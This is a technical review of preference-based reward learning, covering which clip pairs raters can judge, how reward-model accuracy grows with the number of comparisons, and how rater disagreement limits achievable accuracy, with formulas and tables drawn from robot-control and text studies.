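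The difficulty of a pair depends on how far each robot is from the target. Kadokawa and colleagues scale both features to run from 0 to 1, then add a robot's two errors and divide by $\sqrt{2}$ to get its overall error. The more the two robots' overall errors differ, the easier the pair should be to judge. The scale for height covers 40 cm, so a robot that is level but 8 cm too tall has an overall error of $0.2/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.14$. The difference is therefore 0.14 when it is paired with a robot that matches the target exactly, and zero when it is paired with a level robot that is 8 cm too short, which looks very different but is just as far from the target.

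For the pairs with the smallest differences, participants pressed "Can't decide" about 60% of the time. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty. They made no mistakes once the difference exceeded 0.3, and they always chose once it exceeded 0.4. They took about 7 seconds per answer on average.

These conditions were favourable because the participants could see the target and had only two features to compare. Raters who work from a written description and must weigh speed, posture and smoothness will probably be undecided more often.

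If a study discards the share $u$ of pairs that raters can't decide, and the remaining answers contain random errors, the number of comparisons it needs for each correct label is

$$m = \frac{1}{(1-u)(1-2e)^2}$$

| Wrong answers among decided pairs | None undecided | 20% undecided | 60% undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

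The most similar pairs in the rater test therefore require between 2.5 and 7 comparisons per correct label. The table slightly overstates the number of comparisons needed if the study keeps undecided pairs as ties, because a tie still provides some information.

Another experiment by Kadokawa and colleagues shows how much the choice of pairs matters when the labeller stays the same. They replaced the human rater with GPT-5, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, and gave it up to 1,000 pairs per run. On pairs from a standard method based on that of Christiano and colleagues, GPT-5 was undecided 47% of the time, and 62% of its choices were right. On pairs from DAPPER, it was undecided 24% of the time, and 85% of its choices were right.

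By the formula above, 1,000 comparisons were equivalent to about 30 correct labels with the standard method and about 370 with DAPPER. These figures are approximate because the error rates varied by around 15 percentage points between runs, but the standard method learned almost nothing, while DAPPER reached the target. An error rate measured on one set of pairs may therefore not apply to another, even with the same rater.

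### Choosing pairs that people can judge

DAPPER gets clearer pairs by comparing clips from different policies. Standard methods keep adjusting one policy, so its recent clips tend to look alike. DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after every ten labels and compares it with earlier ones. A second network learns from the "Can't decide" answers to predict which pairs a rater could judge. Its predictions influence which policies DAPPER compares and add a bonus to the reward, so that each new policy behaves in a recognisably different way.

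Kadokawa and colleagues estimate that DAPPER needs about a tenth as many labels as earlier methods, though still hundreds. The estimate comes from a simulated labeller that cannot judge a pair when the difference falls below 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, thresholds based on the human test. Clearer pairs explain only part of the reduction, because DAPPER also did better when the labeller could judge every pair.

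The method takes much more computing time per label. A rater gives ten answers in about 70 seconds, but training the next policy takes 12 to 13 minutes on a fast graphics card. Collecting 300 labels would take nearly seven hours, but the rater would work for only 35 minutes of that.

A study that draws its clips from a fixed pool of recordings can't create new behaviour, but it can still avoid unclear pairs. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to map each clip to a point in space. Training moves two clips apart if the labeller could choose between them and together if the labeller could not. It also groups preferred clips with other preferred clips. The system then favours pairs whose distance suggests a clear answer, and from those it picks the pairs on which the reward models' predictions differ most.

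Mu and colleagues tested this with a simulated labeller that skips close pairs, more readily at a setting of 0.7 than at 0.5. The scores below are averages over six runs, shown as percentage success rates for the arm tasks and as return for Walker. OPRL, an earlier method for recorded episodes, selects pairs by disagreement alone.

| Task | True reward | Standard reward model, 0.5 / 0.7 | OPRL, 0.5 / 0.7 | CLARIFY, 0.5 / 0.7 |
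|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial Turn | 76.5 | 14.5 / 16.6 | 57.3 / 63.4 | 77.5 / 79.4 |
| Drawer Open | 98.6 | 50.5 / 45.5 | 72.7 / 46.5 | 83.5 / 78.6 |
| Sweep Into | 79.4 | 23.3 / 17.2 | 61.0 / 52.0 | 68.0 / 59.7 |
| Hammer | 72.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 14.8 / 5.0 | 26.8 / 28.8 |
| Walker, walk | 830 | 323 / 306 | 646 / 664 | 796 / 817 |

CLARIFY had the highest average on all five tasks at both settings. Its advantage over OPRL was largest on Drawer Open at 0.7, where OPRL's success rate fell by 26 points and CLARIFY's by 5. On Hammer, CLARIFY remained far below the policy trained on the true reward. Mu and colleagues also tested CLARIFY with human labellers and report that people could distinguish the pairs it selected more clearly.

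A small study can get some of this benefit without either method by pairing clips from different stages of training or from players of different skill. But it should not choose only the most obvious pairs. When Kadokawa and colleagues made DAPPER favour easily judged pairs too strongly, raters could pick a preferred clip more often, but the comparisons became less varied and the reward model learned less from each one.

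## How does held-out accuracy rise with the number of comparisons?

Held-out accuracy rises quickly over the first few hundred comparisons and slowly after that. On four simulated control tasks, reward models trained on 780 error-free labels reached accuracies between 87% and 94%, and using 67 times as many labels added only two to nine percentage points. Few control papers report held-out accuracy, because most give only the return of the trained policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, for example, describes an experiment that split one set of human labels into training sets of many sizes, which would suit an accuracy curve well, but it gives the results as return.

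### The shape of the curve

A common description of such curves is a power law with a floor:

$$\text{error} = c + b\,n^{-a}$$

The error is the share of held-out pairs that the reward model gets wrong, and $n$ is the number of labels it trained on. The constant $c$ is the error that more labels cannot remove. Part of it comes from raters who disagree, which the next section covers, and part from a network that lacks the inputs or capacity to represent the goal. The constant $b$ sets the initial amount of removable error, and $a$ sets how fast that error shrinks as $n$ grows.

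Each doubling of $n$ multiplies the removable error by $2^{-a}$, which is 0.71 if $a$ is 0.5. Take $c = 0.05$, $b = 2$ and $a = 0.5$ as an illustration:

| Labels | Removable error | Accuracy | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0% | 75.0% | – |
| 200 | 14.1% | 80.9% | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 10.0% | 85.0% | 4.1 points |
| 800 | 7.1% | 87.9% | 2.9 points |
| 1,600 | 5.0% | 90.0% | 2.1 points |

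Each doubling of the number of labels removes the same fraction of the remaining error, so each doubling gains fewer percentage points than the last. A reward model puts a pair in the wrong order when its error in scoring the two clips is larger than the true gap between them. The gains shrink because the first labels are enough to order the obvious pairs, leaving close ones that need more precise scores. If the scoring error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, as random scatter does in an average, and small gaps of every size are about equally common, then the share of wrong pairs also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives $a = 0.5$. Real networks can learn faster or slower than this. The formula also fails for very small $n$, where it can give an error above 50%, which is worse than guessing.

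### Accuracy by label count on control tasks

The fullest data come from Tien and colleagues, who trained reward models on datasets of three sizes. Their tasks include a robot arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a patient, a robot scratching an itch, and a lunar lander. *Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022) uses a simulated maze and reports accuracy with both human and simulated labels.

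| Task | Labeller | Held-out pairs | Accuracy by number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Error-free program | 1,770, from 60 new episodes | 93.9% at 780; 96.2% at 7,140; 96.6% at 52,326 |
| Feeding | Error-free program | As above | 89.1% at 780; 96.0% at 7,140; 97.6% at 52,326 |
| Itch scratching | Error-free program | As above | 86.9% at 780; 91.8% at 7,140; 92.8% at 52,326 |
| Lunar Lander | Error-free program | As above | 92.1% at 780; 93.7% at 7,140; 94.3% at 52,326 |
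| Half-Cheetah | Error-free program | Validation pairs | 97.1% at 780; 99.3% at 7,140; 99.7% at 52,326 |
| Maze | Human | Separate test pairs | 79.8% at 100; 89.6% at 200 |
| Maze | Error-free program | Separate test pairs | 89.5% at 4,115 |

On the feeding task, accuracy rose by about 2.2 points per doubling between 780 and 7,140 labels and by about 0.6 points per doubling after that. On Reacher, the gains were 0.7 and 0.1 points. Half-Cheetah was easier than the rest, probably because its reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs.

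Three points are just enough to solve for the three constants. For the feeding task this gives

$$\text{error} \approx 0.018 + 6.4\,n^{-0.64}$$

The same calculation for the other three tasks with test accuracies gives values of $a$ between about 0.4 and 0.8 and floors between 3% and 7%. These estimates are imprecise. With 60 test episodes, chance could easily have made the last feeding accuracy half a point higher or lower, which would have put $a$ near 0.5 or 0.8. The floors can't come from disagreement, because the labeller made no errors. On itch scratching, the model trained on 52,326 labels got only 95.4% of its own training pairs right, so the network seems to have had trouble representing the goal.

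Comparing training with test accuracy helps a researcher decide whether to buy more labels. On itch scratching with 780 labels, training accuracy was 97.4% and test accuracy 86.9%. A gap that wide means the network has fitted details of the training pairs that don't carry over to new pairs, so more labels should help. With 52,326 labels the gap was under three points, so better inputs or a different network would probably have helped more than additional labels.

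The maze results cover the range that matters most to a small study, but they are less certain. Doubling the human labels from 100 to 200 raised accuracy by ten points, nearly halving the error. Ward and colleagues don't report the size of the test set. If it contained 100 pairs, each accuracy would have a standard error of 3 to 4 points, and the rise would be about two standard errors of the difference. The 4,115 simulated labels gave no higher accuracy than 200 human ones. However, a person watching the maze may have judged by something simpler and easier to learn than the program's reward formula, which had taken about ten hours to design, so this result doesn't show that human labels are 20 times as good.

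Ward and colleagues also tried to extend the human labels to more pairs. They grouped trajectories that stay close to each other at every step, ranked the groups using the labels between their members, and used that ranking to label all 4,115 pairs of dissimilar trajectories. This raised accuracy from 79.8% to 84.7% when they started with 100 human labels, but accuracy barely changed when they started with 200 (89.6% without the extra labels, 89.3% with them).

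For even fewer labels, the best measurements come from artificial data. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) gave random objects 20 attributes each, scored them with a hidden random function, and trained a network with one layer of 64 units on pairs of them. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and error-free labels, average accuracy over 100 runs was 70.8% with 25 labels, 75.7% with 40 and 77.7% with 50. A small network trained from scratch can therefore beat guessing by a wide margin with only 25 labels, although this was not a control task.

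### Counting pairs or counting episodes

Tien and colleagues used every possible pair from 40, 120 and 324 episodes, so their counts are higher than the number of judgements needed to reach those accuracies. The larger sets have more varied behaviour as well as more labels, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The exponent also depends on whether $n$ counts pairs or episodes. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of episodes, so the feeding task's exponent of 0.64 for pairs becomes about 1.3 for episodes.

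Because such labels overlap heavily, a rater who made no errors could simply sort the episodes. Sorting $m$ episodes takes at least $\log_2(m!)$ comparisons, since each answer can at best halve the number of possible orders. Good sorting procedures come close to this minimum.

| Episodes | Possible pairs | Minimum comparisons to sort them | Accuracy on feeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 160 | 89.1% |
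| 120 | 7,140 | 661 | 96.0% |
| 324 | 52,326 | 2,241 | 97.6% |

A careful rater could thus produce the smallest dataset with fewer than 200 comparisons. However, one wrong answer during sorting can put an episode in the wrong place and reverse many of the pairs inferred from its position. A study that sorts its episodes should therefore repeat some comparisons as a check.

The same distinction applies to *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (2022), which trains models to rank clips by qualities such as step size or softness of movement. The experiments use a walking robot, a robot arm, a car changing lanes and a snake, with simulated labels and held-out test pairs. The paper plots accuracy against the number of training samples and concludes that about 200 labelled trajectories, "and the orderings among them", are enough to learn two attributes. But sorting 200 trajectories takes at least 1,246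 comparisons for each attribute, or about 2,500 for both. A second method in the paper needs about 200 pairs, but someone has to choose each pair so that the clips differ by a small, noticeable change in one attribute and little else.

### Curves from text reward models

*Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that the accuracy of reward models for text summaries rose by roughly one percentage point with each doubling of the training data. Newer experiments show that the gain depends heavily on the test set.

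Kaufmann and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters, on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between pairs of responses. After setting aside 2,000 pairs for testing and dropping ties, they had about 5,800 pairs for training. They also tested the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark built from other material. Most of its items offer four responses, so guessing would score about 25%. Each figure below is an average over 30 runs:

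| Training pairs (approximate) | MultiPref accuracy, two passes over the data | MultiPref accuracy, three passes | RewardBench 2, three passes | RewardBench 2, ResponseRank with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 71.8% | 71.0% | 33.2% | 30.0% |
| 1,160 | 73.5% | 71.9% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| 2,900 | 74.2% | 71.2% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| 4,050 | 74.2% | 71.0% | 49.0% | 53.1% |
| 5,800 | 74.2% | 70.9% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

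With two passes, ten times as many pairs raised MultiPref accuracy by only 2.4 points, an average of 0.7 per doubling, and most of the gain came from the first doubling. With a third pass, accuracy stayed flat as pairs were added. On RewardBench 2, the same extra pairs raised the score by 19 points. A study that tested only on pairs like its training pairs would have stopped at about 1,200 labels and missed most of the improvement on RewardBench 2.

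The last column shows the method *ResponseRank* is named after. It uses an extra signal of preference strength, such as how quickly people answered or how many of them agreed. The method sorts a small group of comparisons by this signal and trains the model to give stronger preferences larger differences in score. Each group also includes an imaginary comparison, ranked last, with a score difference of zero, which penalizes the model for scoring a preferred response below a rejected one. For a group with only one real comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

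Using agreement between annotators as its signal, ResponseRank matched ordinary training on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs, though at 580 pairs it did no better than ordinary training. The agreement signal comes from four annotations of each pair, so using 70% of the pairs takes 2.8 times as many judgements as ordinary training on all of them with one annotation each. Kaufmann and colleagues present agreement as a proof of concept. Response time, which requires no extra judgements, scored 47.2% as the signal with all the pairs, below the 52.6% of ordinary training. They suggest that annotators' times were a poor guide to preference because the same task also asked for ratings and written reasons. A study of short clips, where the rater only presses a key, might get a cleaner signal.

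Extra pairs don't always help, even on a broad test. Liu and colleagues (2025), who built the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, found that pooling more preference pairs without curating them did not improve performance.

### Comparing the best of many

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied how the choice of pairs affects the rise in accuracy with the number of comparisons. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the training pair is that response and one of the others. With $N = 2$ this is an ordinary comparison. On prompts from a public preference dataset, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$. The judge was one of the Skywork reward models, so the labels contain no human error.

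A larger $N$ makes the two sides differ more. Suppose one response beats 90% of what the language model writes and another beats 60%. In a simplified setting where the rejected response is a fresh random draw, the difference in score that the reward model learns from unlimited data is about

$$(N-1)\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}$$

This is 0.4 for $N = 2$ and 6.1 for $N = 16$. A small error in either score could reverse the first difference but not the second, so the model needs fewer pairs to get the order right with $N = 16$. But the winner of a large group is nearly always excellent, so the data contain few comparisons between two mediocre responses. On artificial data, a large $N$ was better when pairs were few, but $N = 2$ was as good at 8,192 pairs and up to ten points better than $N = 8$ at 131,072. In the text experiments, the advantage of a large $N$ disappeared as pairs became plentiful,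 but a small $N$ never became better.

In the main result, the method uses a quarter as many pairs, but it would not save a human rater any comparisons. Finding the best of 16 candidates takes 15 pairwise comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one. The 2,048 pairs would therefore take 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for the ordinary pairs. Pukdee and colleagues put the number for each group at $\log_2 N$, or four, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, not the number of matches. Even with four comparisons per group, the total would be 8,192, the same as without the method.

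The paper suggests that a rater might pick the best of 16 images at a glance, but clips take time to watch. The $N = 16$ dataset contains twice as many responses as the $N = 2$ dataset, so with clips the rater would have to watch twice as much footage. A study that runs a tournament should train on all the rater's answers, since each one is a pairwise label.

### Why the text curves don't transfer to control

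Pretraining gives a text reward model most of the features it needs to predict preferences. Pukdee and colleagues froze their Llama model, which already turned each response into numbers that reflect its content and style, and trained only a linear layer on top, with about 4,000 weights. The Reacher network of Tien and colleagues is a tiny fraction of the size, but all of its roughly 10,000 weights must be learned from the labels alone. The labels must therefore also be enough to determine which of its 13 inputs matter.

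This difference should make control curves start lower and rise for longer. The text model in MultiPref was already at 71% with 580 pairs and had only a few points to gain. Accuracies above 95% are common in control because the simulated labeller is consistent and the goal is often a simple formula, whereas a text model has to predict people who often disagree. One point per doubling is therefore no basis for planning a control study. Between 780 and 7,140 labels, the gain on the four control tasks ranged from 0.5 to 2.2 points per doubling, and it is probably larger with fewer than 780 labels.

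### What else moves the curve

Accuracy depends on how much the two items in each test pair differ. Tien and colleagues made their episodes by mixing an expert's actions with random ones, in proportions from none to all, so many test pairs compare a competent robot with a flailing one. Suppose a model gets 99% of obvious pairs right and 65% of close ones. Its accuracy is 95.6% if one test pair in ten is close and 82% if half of them are. Readers can't compare such figures without knowing the mix. A study should report accuracy separately for close and obvious pairs, for example by grouping them by the stage of training or the skill of the player.

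The training pairs should cover the distinctions that matter to the study. Pukdee and colleagues varied the mix of responses in their pool and found that accuracy tends to rise when more responses fall between the ones the model must tell apart. Adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy at judging whether answers were harmful, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it. By the same logic, a reward model that must distinguish a good gait from a fair one needs clips of intermediate gaits, which a pool of experts and beginners would not provide.

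Label noise lowers accuracy in two ways, because it affects the labels used for testing as well as those used for training. Kaufmann and colleagues trained control reward models on 4,000 simulated labels for pairs of 50-step segments, and added random noise to the reward behind the labels. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the reward. These are the validation accuracies with the ordinary loss, averaged over five runs:

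| Task | No noise | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 99.5% | 98.0% | 93.0% | 85.7% |
| Walker | 99.6% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 88.3% |
| Swimmer | 94.8% | 90.4% | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Car merging onto a motorway | 84.5% | 82.8% | 78.9% | 71.2% |

The validation labels seem to contain the same noise, so even a perfect reward model would have scored below 100% in the last three columns. In the first column, where the labels are clean, accuracy ranged from 84.5% to 99.6% across tasks, with the same number of labels and the same kind of network. The Half-Cheetah figure is close to the 99.3% that Tien and colleagues measured with 7,140 labels, even though the two teams made their clips differently.

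Kaufmann and colleagues' artificial data fit the earlier point that mistakes do less harm on close pairs than on obvious ones. Some of their simulated labellers were wrong about 8% of the time, mostly when the two objects had similar scores. If those mistakes had been spread evenly, 50 such labels would be worth about 35 correct ones under the previous section's rule, and 35 correct labels gave 74% accuracy. The measured accuracy was 76% to 77%, about a point lower than with error-free labels.

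A larger network seldom helps a small study. When Tien and colleagues increased the size of their reward networks, validation accuracy and policy return both tended to fall on the 780-label datasets. Only the feeding task with 52,326 labels improved steadily with size. Removing inputs is more promising. On Reacher, removing joint angles, velocities and other quantities that don't enter the true reward slightly raised validation and test accuracy. A researcher who knows that the goal depends only on the distance to a target can leave out the other inputs before collecting any labels.

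## What accuracy can a reward model reach when raters disagree?

If two raters often choose different clips, no reward model can match them both, so held-out accuracy has a limit below 100%. This limit is usually higher than the rate at which raters agree, though many researchers treat the two as equal. When raters agree on 73% of pairs, the best possible reward model would match a single rater's label on between 73% and 84% of them, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

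### From agreement rate to accuracy ceiling

Take one pair of clips and let $p$ be the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first clip. Two independent raters agree if both choose the first, which has probability $p^2$, or if both choose the second, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. Averaging over all pairs gives the agreement rate:

$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right]$$

A reward model gives the same answer every time it scores a pair, so the best it can do is pick the side that most raters prefer. The accuracy ceiling is therefore

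$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(p,\,1-p)\right]$$

If 80% of raters prefer the first clip, two raters agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, but a model that picks the first clip matches a rater with probability 0.80. The model does better because it always picks the clip most raters prefer, whereas a second rater picks the other clip 20% of the time.

To relate the two averages, let $d = |2p-1|$ measure how one-sided the raters' choices are. It is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone agrees. Substituting $p = (1 \pm d)/2$ into both definitions gives

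$$A = \frac{1+\mathbb{E}[d^2]}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{1+\mathbb{E}[d]}{2}$$

Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, $d^2$ is never larger than $d$, so $C$ is at least $A$. The two are equal only when every pair is either unanimous or a coin toss. For the upper limit, note that the variance of $d$ cannot be negative, so $(\mathbb{E}[d])^2 \le \mathbb{E}[d^2] = 2A-1$. Taking the square root gives

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

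The ceiling reaches this upper end when $d$ is the same for every pair, for example when raters split 84 to 16 on every pair.

| Agreement rate $A$ | $\sqrt{2A-1}$ | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

A reward model whose held-out accuracy is below the agreement rate can still improve. If its accuracy is inside the range, it may or may not have reached its ceiling, and finding out requires more raters per pair.

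The upper end restates an old result about nearest-neighbor classifiers. *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) studies a classifier that copies the label of the most similar known example. With unlimited data, that example is practically identical to the new one, so copying its label is like asking a second rater. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives the classifier's error in this limit as $2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$, which is at most $2R^*(1-R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the lowest possible error. Replacing $2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ with $1-A$ and $R^*$ with $1-C$ gives the bound above.

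The bound also implies $A \ge C^2 + (1-C)^2$, so a minimum for the ceiling gives a minimum for agreement. Ward and colleagues' maze model matched 89.6% of its human test labels, so the ceiling on those pairs is at least that high, apart from sampling error. Two independent labels for the same pair would therefore agree at least 81% of the time.

### Why a model can agree with raters more than they agree with each other

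In a 2017 review, Boguslav and Cohen found no evidence that agreement between annotators limits a model's accuracy, and counted 20 systems, in six papers, that had exceeded the supposed limit. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) cite this review in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They report that belief in the limit is common in language research and appears in papers, lectures and textbook slides.

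Richie and colleagues then tested the claim with two simulated annotators. Each item was a random number $x$ from a standard normal distribution, and each annotator answered "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 of these labels and tested it on 100 new items that both annotators had labelled. Over 100 repeats, the model's average F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) was 0.67 against the annotators' labels, compared with 0.58 for the annotators against each other.

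The formulas for $A$ and $C$ predict a gap of this kind. In this set-up $d^2$ averages 0.17 and $d$ averages 0.35, so the annotators should agree on 59% of items and the best model should match one of them on 67%. The bounds alone would place the ceiling between 59% and 71%.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators opposite leanings and hid from the model one of the variables the annotators used. The model still beat the agreement rate over a broad range of settings, but it fell short when the hidden variable was important enough. The ceiling $C$ assumes that the reward model receives all the information the raters use. If raters prefer a robot that places its feet softly and the network receives no information about contact forces, the network's accuracy limit is lower than $C$, and more labels won't raise it.

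Low agreement is still a warning. Across the 100 repeats of the first experiment, agreement and model performance had a correlation of 0.48.

### Why Cohen's kappa is not a ceiling

Many papers report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

When each side of a comparison wins half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and $\kappa = 2A-1$, so an agreement rate $A$ of 0.73 corresponds to a kappa of 0.46. Guessing gives a kappa of 0 and an accuracy of 0.5, so 0.46 is better than guessing as a kappa but worse as an accuracy.

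Even when the model's accuracy is converted to the same scale, its kappa with a single rater can exceed the raters' kappa with each other. The best model's kappa with a single rater is $2C-1$, which can be as high as $\sqrt{\kappa}$, or 0.68 in this example. In Richie and colleagues' first simulation, the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16, and the model's kappa with them was about 0.35.

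Kappa also depends on how often raters use each answer. If two raters agree on 90% of pairs and each chooses the left clip half the time, kappa is 0.80. If both choose the left clip 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82% and kappa falls to 0.44. In *$R^3$* (2026), a study that trains robots to reason in natural language, 90% agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.837 because raters graded on a scale with more than two levels, which lowered chance agreement to about 39%. The formula $A = (1+\kappa)/2$ converts a published kappa into an agreement rate only if there are two answers and raters choose both about equally often. Placing the clips on random sides usually balances the two answers.

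### How test labels and test pairs change the ceiling

The ceiling belongs to a particular set of pairs and a particular way of labelling them, so a researcher can raise it without touching the reward model. One way is to test against a majority of three raters instead of one. The majority prefers the more popular side with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is now the popular side's share. At an agreement rate of 0.73 with the same split on every pair, $p$ is 0.84 and the majority picks the popular side 93% of the time, so the ceiling rises from 0.84 to 0.93. For agreement rates of 0.65 and 0.80, the highest possible ceilings rise to 0.87 and 0.96. If the disagreement comes entirely from coin-toss pairs, however, the majority vote on those pairs is also a coin toss and the ceiling stays at 0.73.

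A reward model that picks the popular side on 90% of these 84-to-16 pairs would have an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16, or about 77%, against single labels. The same model on the same clips would have an accuracy of 84% against majority labels. Majority labels are worth having because they give a better estimate of how often the model picks the popular side, but the two accuracies should not be plotted on the same learning curve.

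A related mistake is to compare each rater with a majority that includes that rater. Three raters who tossed coins would each match their majority 75% of the time, because all three would agree in a quarter of cases and two of the three would be in the majority otherwise. If $M$ is the average match with the majority and no pair gets three different answers, two raters agree with each other at a rate of $2M-1$. In *$R^3$*, the three human raters matched their own majority on 94.7% of responses. The paper uses this figure as a reference for three AI judges, which matched the majority on 90% to 93%. By the formula, the raters agreed with each other on only about 89%, so all three judges matched the majority at least as often as one rater matched another.

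Dropping ties also raises measured agreement, since pairs that somebody calls a tie tend to divide raters. In *AlignDiff* (2023), a method that trains simulated robots to show a requested amount of some quality, three annotators judged the same 100 pairs of Walker videos for five qualities. All three gave the same answer about speed on 84% of all pairs and on 99% of pairs without an "equivalent performance" answer. For "humanness" (how much the robot moves like a person), dropping ties raised the rate from 72% to 86%.

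*WorldMark* (2026) found the same link between ties and disagreement when forty people compared AI-generated videos of interactive worlds on ten criteria. People and an automatic metric agreed less on criteria with more ties (correlation −0.76). Agreement averaged 85.1% with ties excluded and 87.0% with ties counted as agreement.

Selecting clear pairs has the largest effect on the accuracy a model can reach. Suppose half the test pairs split raters 95 to 5 and the other half 65 to 35. Two raters then agree 72.5% of the time, and a perfect model matches 80% of single labels. If the researcher removes the unclear half, the same model scores 95%. A study that reports a filtered figure should therefore also give the accuracy on all decided pairs and the share of pairs it removed.

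Filtering the training pairs in the same way can make the model worse. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons of text summaries, and tested them on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons. The model trained on a mixture of high- and low-agreement comparisons was the most accurate, ahead of the one trained on the comparisons with the highest agreement. The model trained on those with the lowest agreement was clearly the least accurate.

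### Published agreement rates

Few studies of simulated agents have two people label the same pair. *The Imitator Game* (2026) collected 15,000 comparisons of simulated robot episodes from ten people, but only one person judged each, so nobody can calculate an agreement rate. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) plots the choices of five people who labelled simulated robot hands. They mostly favoured the same policies, but each saw a different random sample, so some of the differences between them may come from the clips. AlignDiff had the same problem with its main dataset and asked three of its annotators back to label a shared set.

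When three raters choose between two answers, the share of unanimous pairs $U$ understates how often two of them agree. On every divided pair, one of the three possible pairings still agrees, so

$$A = U + \frac{1-U}{3} = \frac{1+2U}{3}$$

AlignDiff's unanimity rate of 86% for humanness, for example, means that two raters agreed on about 91% of those pairs.

Agreement rates are lower in older text data. According to Gooding and Mansoor, the researchers who compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 agreed 72% of the time overall, ranging from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest.

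| Material | Whose answers | Reported rate | Two raters agree | Ceiling against one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed (AlignDiff) | Three raters, ties dropped | 99% | 99% | 99–100% |
| Walker, left or right leg (AlignDiff) | As above | 97% | 98% | 98–99% |
| Walker, stride length (AlignDiff) | As above | 93% | 95% | 95–98% |
| Walker, torso height (AlignDiff) | As above | 91% | 94% | 94–97% |
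| Walker, humanness (AlignDiff) | As above | 86% | 91% | 91–95% |
| Graded robot answers in text, 2026 ($R^3$) | One rater and a majority that includes them | 94.7% | 89% | – |
| Summaries, easiest, 2020 | Two researchers | 80% | 80% | 80–89% |
| Summaries, whole dataset, 2020 | Two raters | 72% | 72% | 72–83% |
| Summaries, hardest, 2020 | Two researchers | 65% | 65% | 65–77% |

The simulated-robot figures are high partly because the questions were narrow. AlignDiff asked about one visible quality at a time and gave annotators detailed guidelines. The figures are also imprecise. With 100 pairs, a rate of 86% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and dropping ties leaves fewer than 100.

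For some newer text data, model accuracy alone is enough to calculate a minimum for rater agreement. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary reward model picked the human winner on 87.5% of 120 maths comparisons and 73.9% of 195 coding comparisons, with ties removed. By the reversed bound, two raters would agree on at least 78% of the maths pairs and 61% of the coding pairs, apart from sampling error. The coding minimum is a weak guide to actual agreement, because the model's accuracy may be far below its ceiling.

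Gooding and Mansoor report that, in the 2020 data, taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement from 72% to 77%. If the comparison was with one further rater, agreement would rise to 78% when raters split in the same proportion on every pair, and would stay at 72% when every pair is either unanimous or a coin toss. The reported 77% is close to the first case, which suggests a ceiling nearer 83% than 72%. The pairs clearly varied, though, since 22 votes split evenly on one comparison and all 22 went to the same summary on another.

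Researchers can use these ceilings to judge whether rater disagreement is limiting a reward model's accuracy. *AlignDiff* trained its model of the five qualities on 800, 1,600 and 3,200 human labels and reports the highest test accuracy during each run. On stride length, accuracy stayed at 83% throughout. The ceiling is at least 95% without ties, so disagreement doesn't explain the lack of improvement unless the test set contained many ties. On humanness, the quality raters agreed on least, accuracy rose from 79% to 88%, the largest gain of the five but still below the ceiling of 91% to 95%.

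*R2S-Eval* (2026) ranks robot policies by showing videos of them to vision-language models. It reports how well the models match people but not how well people match each other. On pairs of videos from simulated copies of real robot tasks, eight models matched the majority vote of three people between 88.5% and 93.0% of the time. A model can be expected to match such a majority 93% of the time only if two raters agree on at least 73% of pairs, so these raters probably agreed at least that often. It is unknown whether the models matched the majority more often than a single rater would.

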